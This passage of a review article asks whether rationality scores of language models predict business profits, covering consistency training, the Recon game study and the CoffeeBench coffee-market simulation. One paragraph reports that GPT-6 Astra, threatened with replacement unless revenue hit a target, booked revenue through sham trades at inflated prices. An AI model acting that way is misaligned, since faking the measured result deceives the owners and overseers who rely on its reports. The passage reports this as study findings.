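The models also gave lower prices for selling everyday items than for buying them, the opposite of what people usually do. An agent that traded at such prices would be open to a money pump. Tak and colleagues suspected that models read "sell" as "get rid of", but selling prices stayed lower even when the prompt described the item as a gift that someone else wanted to buy. The prices were hypothetical, so the models may have been estimating fair prices instead of the least they would accept and the most they would pay.

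One mistake did disappear in a larger model. Qwen3-4B required less extra money for a longer wait, which makes no sense for someone who prefers money sooner. Qwen3-8B required more, as a rational chooser would.

### Making consistency a training target

Training usually needs correct answers or human ratings. Andrews points out that training for consistency needs neither, because a program can find contradictions in the model's own answers. The program would generate budget problems, collect the model's choices and calculate 1 − CCEI as a penalty. Training would then adjust the model to reduce the penalty. The coffee and tea shopper with a CCEI of 0.8 would receive a penalty of 0.2.

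For probabilities, the penalty is the largest profit a trader could guarantee per dollar bet. The contradictory stock forecasts that let a trader make 3.34 cents from three $1 bets would have a penalty of about 1.1 cents per dollar.

Andrews also suggests describing the same problem in several ways and penalising contradictions between the answers. This would target the wording effects that a single set of budget tasks misses. A second model could look for problems that expose new contradictions.

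Andrews didn't train a model with these penalties, so we don't know how much they would improve its choices. A model might learn to avoid them with a simple rule, such as always splitting its budget evenly, without earning any more for its owner. The penalties would also do little for a model that already passes the budget tests. GPT-4o's average penalty in the 2025 tests would have been at most 0.006.

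Language models can learn from examples of rational behaviour. Andrews cites a 2026 study by Qiu and colleagues in which models trained on the predictions of a program that updates beliefs correctly became much better at updating their own, including on new tasks.

In *GARP-EFM*, Aguiar and Kashaev (2026) applied the same idea to Chronos-2, an Amazon model that forecasts series of numbers. They trained it on purchases by simulated consumers whose choices satisfied GARP, then had it predict the choices of 154 real people. The training reduced its error by 31% for the next choice and by 17% to 18% over the next 5 to 15 choices. Chronos-2 isn't a language model and only predicted what other people would buy, so the experiment doesn't show that such training would make an agent better at running a shop.

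### From economics problems to strategic games

In *Reasoning Like an Economist*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a language model on economics problems and tested it on games that weren't in the training set. They started with a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model from DeepSeek and called the trained version Recon. They first trained the model on 868 worked solutions by a stronger model, then used reinforcement learning to reward correct answers to 1,800 problems on topics such as game theory and behavioural biases.

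On 300 new problems of the same kinds, the number of correct answers rose from 145 to 179 after training on the worked solutions, and to 186 after reinforcement learning. The final score is 62%, although the paper gives 63%.

Zhou and colleagues then had copies of the model play each of ten games against each other 20 times. They counted how often the players reached a Nash equilibrium, an outcome in which neither player could do better by changing only their own move. The share rose from 59% to 68.5%. Two games produced about three-quarters of the net improvement, and two others got worse. One of the two that got worse was about competition between two firms, the closest of the ten to running a shop. Its share fell from 15% to 10%, a difference of one play out of 20.

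Players can reach an equilibrium and still earn less than they could have. Suppose two shops each earn $100 a day if both keep their prices high and $60 if both cut them. If only one cuts, it earns $120 and the other earns $30. Each shop earns more by cutting, whatever the other does, so in equilibrium both cut and earn $60. The prisoner's dilemma has the same structure, so Recon's improvement from 95% to 100% in that game meant it more often reached the outcome that was worse for both players.

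Recon's average win rate against GPT-4o-mini in another set of ten games was 56%, up from 49% before training. It won nine of ten negotiations, up from seven. But each game was played only ten times, so the overall improvement could be due to chance.

### Eight models run a coffee roaster

*CoffeeBench* tests whether better reasoning leads to higher profits. Its simulated market has two farmers, two roasters and two retailers, each starting with $7,000 in cash. The model under test runs one roaster for 90 days, buying green coffee from the farmers and selling roasted coffee to the retailers. Claude Sonnet 5.5 runs the other five firms. The agents negotiate prices, extend credit to each other and lose stock that they keep too long. Their stated goal is net income.

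The table shows averages over three runs. Gross margin is the share of sales revenue left after paying for the goods.

| Model | Net income, highest effort | Gross margin | Net income, low effort | Gross margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | $15,925 | 52% | $3,705 | 48% |
| GPT-6 Astra | $14,369 | 40% | $4,538 | 30% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $5,577 | 24% | $453 | 18% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | $5,040 | 29% | −$543 | 34% |
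| Kimi K3.1 Pro | $3,559 | 28% | $5,559 | 33% |
| GLM-5.3 | $2,644 | 23% | $2,381 | 30% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | $2,471 | 18% | $2,119 | 34% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | −$210 | 8% | $4,164 | 23% |
| Fixed rule | $3,163 | 34% | – | – |

At the highest effort, five of the eight models beat a rule written in advance. Even Sonnet earned only about half of an optimistic estimate of what a roaster could earn.

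Anthropic doesn't publish its models' sizes, but Opus is its largest model line, Sonnet the middle one and Haiku the smallest. Opus earned about a third as much as Sonnet and about the same as Haiku. Sonnet and Opus had similar sales, so Sonnet's higher margin explains roughly nine-tenths of the difference in income. Sonnet sold its coffee at higher prices than Opus and bought it for less. It offered farmers 15% less than their asking price on average, while the other models offered 2% to 9% less. The farmers lowered their prices over time, and Sonnet eventually paid about $4 a kilogram while the others paid $5 to $7.

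Sonnet's hard bargaining helped its own firm but reduced the market's total earnings. Compared with the runs in which Opus managed the roaster, Sonnet's firm earned about $10,000 more and the other five firms together earned about $18,000 less. Hard bargaining works here partly because each farmer has only two roasters to sell to.

Opus did much better when the researchers changed the program that connects the models to the simulation. It then earned $12,194 and Sonnet earned $17,009, a difference that could easily be chance with three runs each. Results also depended on the job. Opus earned slightly more than Sonnet in 30-day runs as a farmer, and GPT-6 Astra beat both as a retailer. These results are evidence against a simple rule that larger models earn more, but they don't show that Sonnet is generally the better manager.

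### What more reasoning effort changed

In the coffee market, the cleanest comparison is between effort settings, because the model stays the same. The eight models earned an average of about $6,200 at the highest effort and $2,800 at low effort. Six models earned more with higher effort, although for GLM and DeepSeek the difference was smaller than the variation between runs. Kimi and Gemini earned less.

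Only Sonnet, Astra and Opus had higher margins at the highest effort. Sales, however, rose for all six models that earned more and fell for the two that earned less. At low effort, Sonnet still had a 48% margin, but its sales were less than half as large and it took a third as many actions. Much of its gain from higher effort therefore came from selling more at similar margins.

Some of the extra work went into building tools. At the highest effort, GPT-6 Astra wrote a program that accepted offers above a minimum price, paid bills on time and listed unsold stock, while at low effort it typed every command separately. A program like this keeps applying a policy the model has chosen, so it could reduce the knowing-doing gap as well as save time.

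Skill at pursuing a goal can also make a badly chosen goal more dangerous. In another test, the researchers told both roasters that they would be replaced unless they reached $20,000 in revenue within 30 days. When GPT-6 Astra ran both firms, they sold each other coffee at inflated prices in all three runs. In one run, each sold the other 30 kilograms at $1,000 a kilogram, about 60 times the market price. Across the three runs, the first firm averaged $34,514 in revenue but $187 in net income. Sonnet refused such trades. The trades also stopped when the researchers stated in the prompt that booking revenue through sham transactions was fraud.

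### Separating the causes

Model size, reasoning training, reasoning effort and release date often change together. The comparisons below come closest to changing one at a time.

| Factor | Comparison | Result | What else may have changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | Olmo-3-7B-Think and 32B-Think on stated odds | No visible difference | Details of training |
| Reasoning training | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Far more reliable choices on stated odds | Mathematical knowledge, and how long each reasons before answering |
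| Reasoning effort | The same eight models in *CoffeeBench* | Six earned more | Number of actions, use of programs |
| Release date | Record scores on Vending-Bench 2 | About $822 more each month | Size, training, effort and skill with tools |

No business task cleanly isolates the effect of model size. In choice experiments, Bini and colleagues found that larger models answered questions about beliefs more rationally than smaller models of the same generation, but questions about preferences less rationally. The models they tested were from 2024 or earlier.

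Newer models tend to do better on Vending-Bench 2, but the trend alone doesn't explain why. They may have better training data, more practice as agents or a higher default effort. In CoffeeBench, all eight models were recent, but their incomes still differed by about $16,000. A new model therefore isn't guaranteed to make a profit, as the 15 losses in Make Me a Million-Bench also showed.

A better experiment would start with one open model in two sizes. Researchers would train a reasoning version and a conversational version of each, then run all four at low and high effort in the same simulated shop. The eight combinations would show whether, for example, extra effort helps only models with reasoning training. Each combination would need many runs, because three runs weren't enough to rank Sonnet and Opus reliably.

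### Models tested in both settings

If choice experiments predicted business results, models that did well in the experiments would tend to do well at running a business. Several models have been tested both ways, though in different studies.

| Model | Choice experiment | Business or spending task |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Average CCEI of 0.994 to 1.000 | Newsvendor orders that would lose 60 francs a round when stock was expensive |
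| GPT-4.1 | Correlation below 0.5 with expected-value choices (Ge and colleagues) | Earned almost nothing from paid coding contracts |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Correlation of at least 0.86 with expected-value choices (Ge and colleagues) | Went over budget on 99% of easy questions in *EcoAgent-Bench* |
| GPT-5.4 | One of 28 models in the St. Petersburg study, where 25 found the $21 expected value | Best of four in *STOCKTAKE*, with a mean skill of 0.62 |
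| GPT-5.5 | One of four models whose choices and prices conflicted 31% of the time on average | Best of seven in *RetailBench*, but finished 19% below its starting money |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | In the same group of four as GPT-5.5 | Finished 66% below its starting money in *RetailBench*; mean skill of −0.23 in *STOCKTAKE* |

GPT-4o is the clearest example of a model that scored almost perfectly on consistency but followed a losing policy. Gemini 2.5 Pro chose well between gambles but overspent on tools even though it could see their prices. These examples show that a good choice score doesn't guarantee a good result, but they can't show how strongly the two are related. The tasks differ from row to row, and the table gives group results from the choice experiments for the last three models, so it can't be used to rank them.

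Fish and colleagues found that a model's lottery choices didn't predict its advice on real dilemmas. This makes it less likely that lottery choices would predict business decisions, although giving advice is different from making a profit.

### Why a near-perfect score predicts little

Nearly every model now scores close to the maximum CCEI, so the test is saturated. If two models both have a CCEI of 1, any profit forecast based only on that score must be the same for both. The score couldn't explain the difference if one then earned $15,000 and the other lost money.

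Tiny differences near the maximum don't help much, because they may be chance. The correlation that researchers observe is roughly

true correlation × √reliability,

where reliability is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between models. Suppose consistency and profit have a true correlation of 0.8, but only 10% of the variation in scores is real. The observed correlation would be about 0.8 × √0.1 ≈ 0.25. With eight models, as in CoffeeBench, a correlation has to exceed about 0.71 before it passes the usual 5% test for chance. A strong relationship would be practically invisible.

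People's scores vary more than models' scores. In the data Aguiar and Kashaev used, 154 people had an average CCEI of 0.87 over 50 three-good budgets, and only 13% satisfied GARP. That is enough variation to compare scores with income or wealth, as economists have done.

The gambles used by Ge and colleagues still distinguish reasoning models from conversational ones, but they do little to distinguish the best reasoning models from one another. A company choosing an agent to run a shop will mostly compare reasoning models, so it needs a harder test. A saturated test can still rule out an unusually inconsistent model or show that a new version has become worse.

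More goods and more budgets might spread the scores out again, but the test should also measure something that affects profit. In CoffeeBench, Sonnet's advantage over Opus came mostly from its higher margin, which depended on the prices it negotiated with farmers and retailers. A short bargaining test might have predicted this better than lottery questions. Researchers could check this by giving models both kinds of test before they run the roaster. With 20 models instead of eight, a correlation of about 0.44 would be statistically significant.
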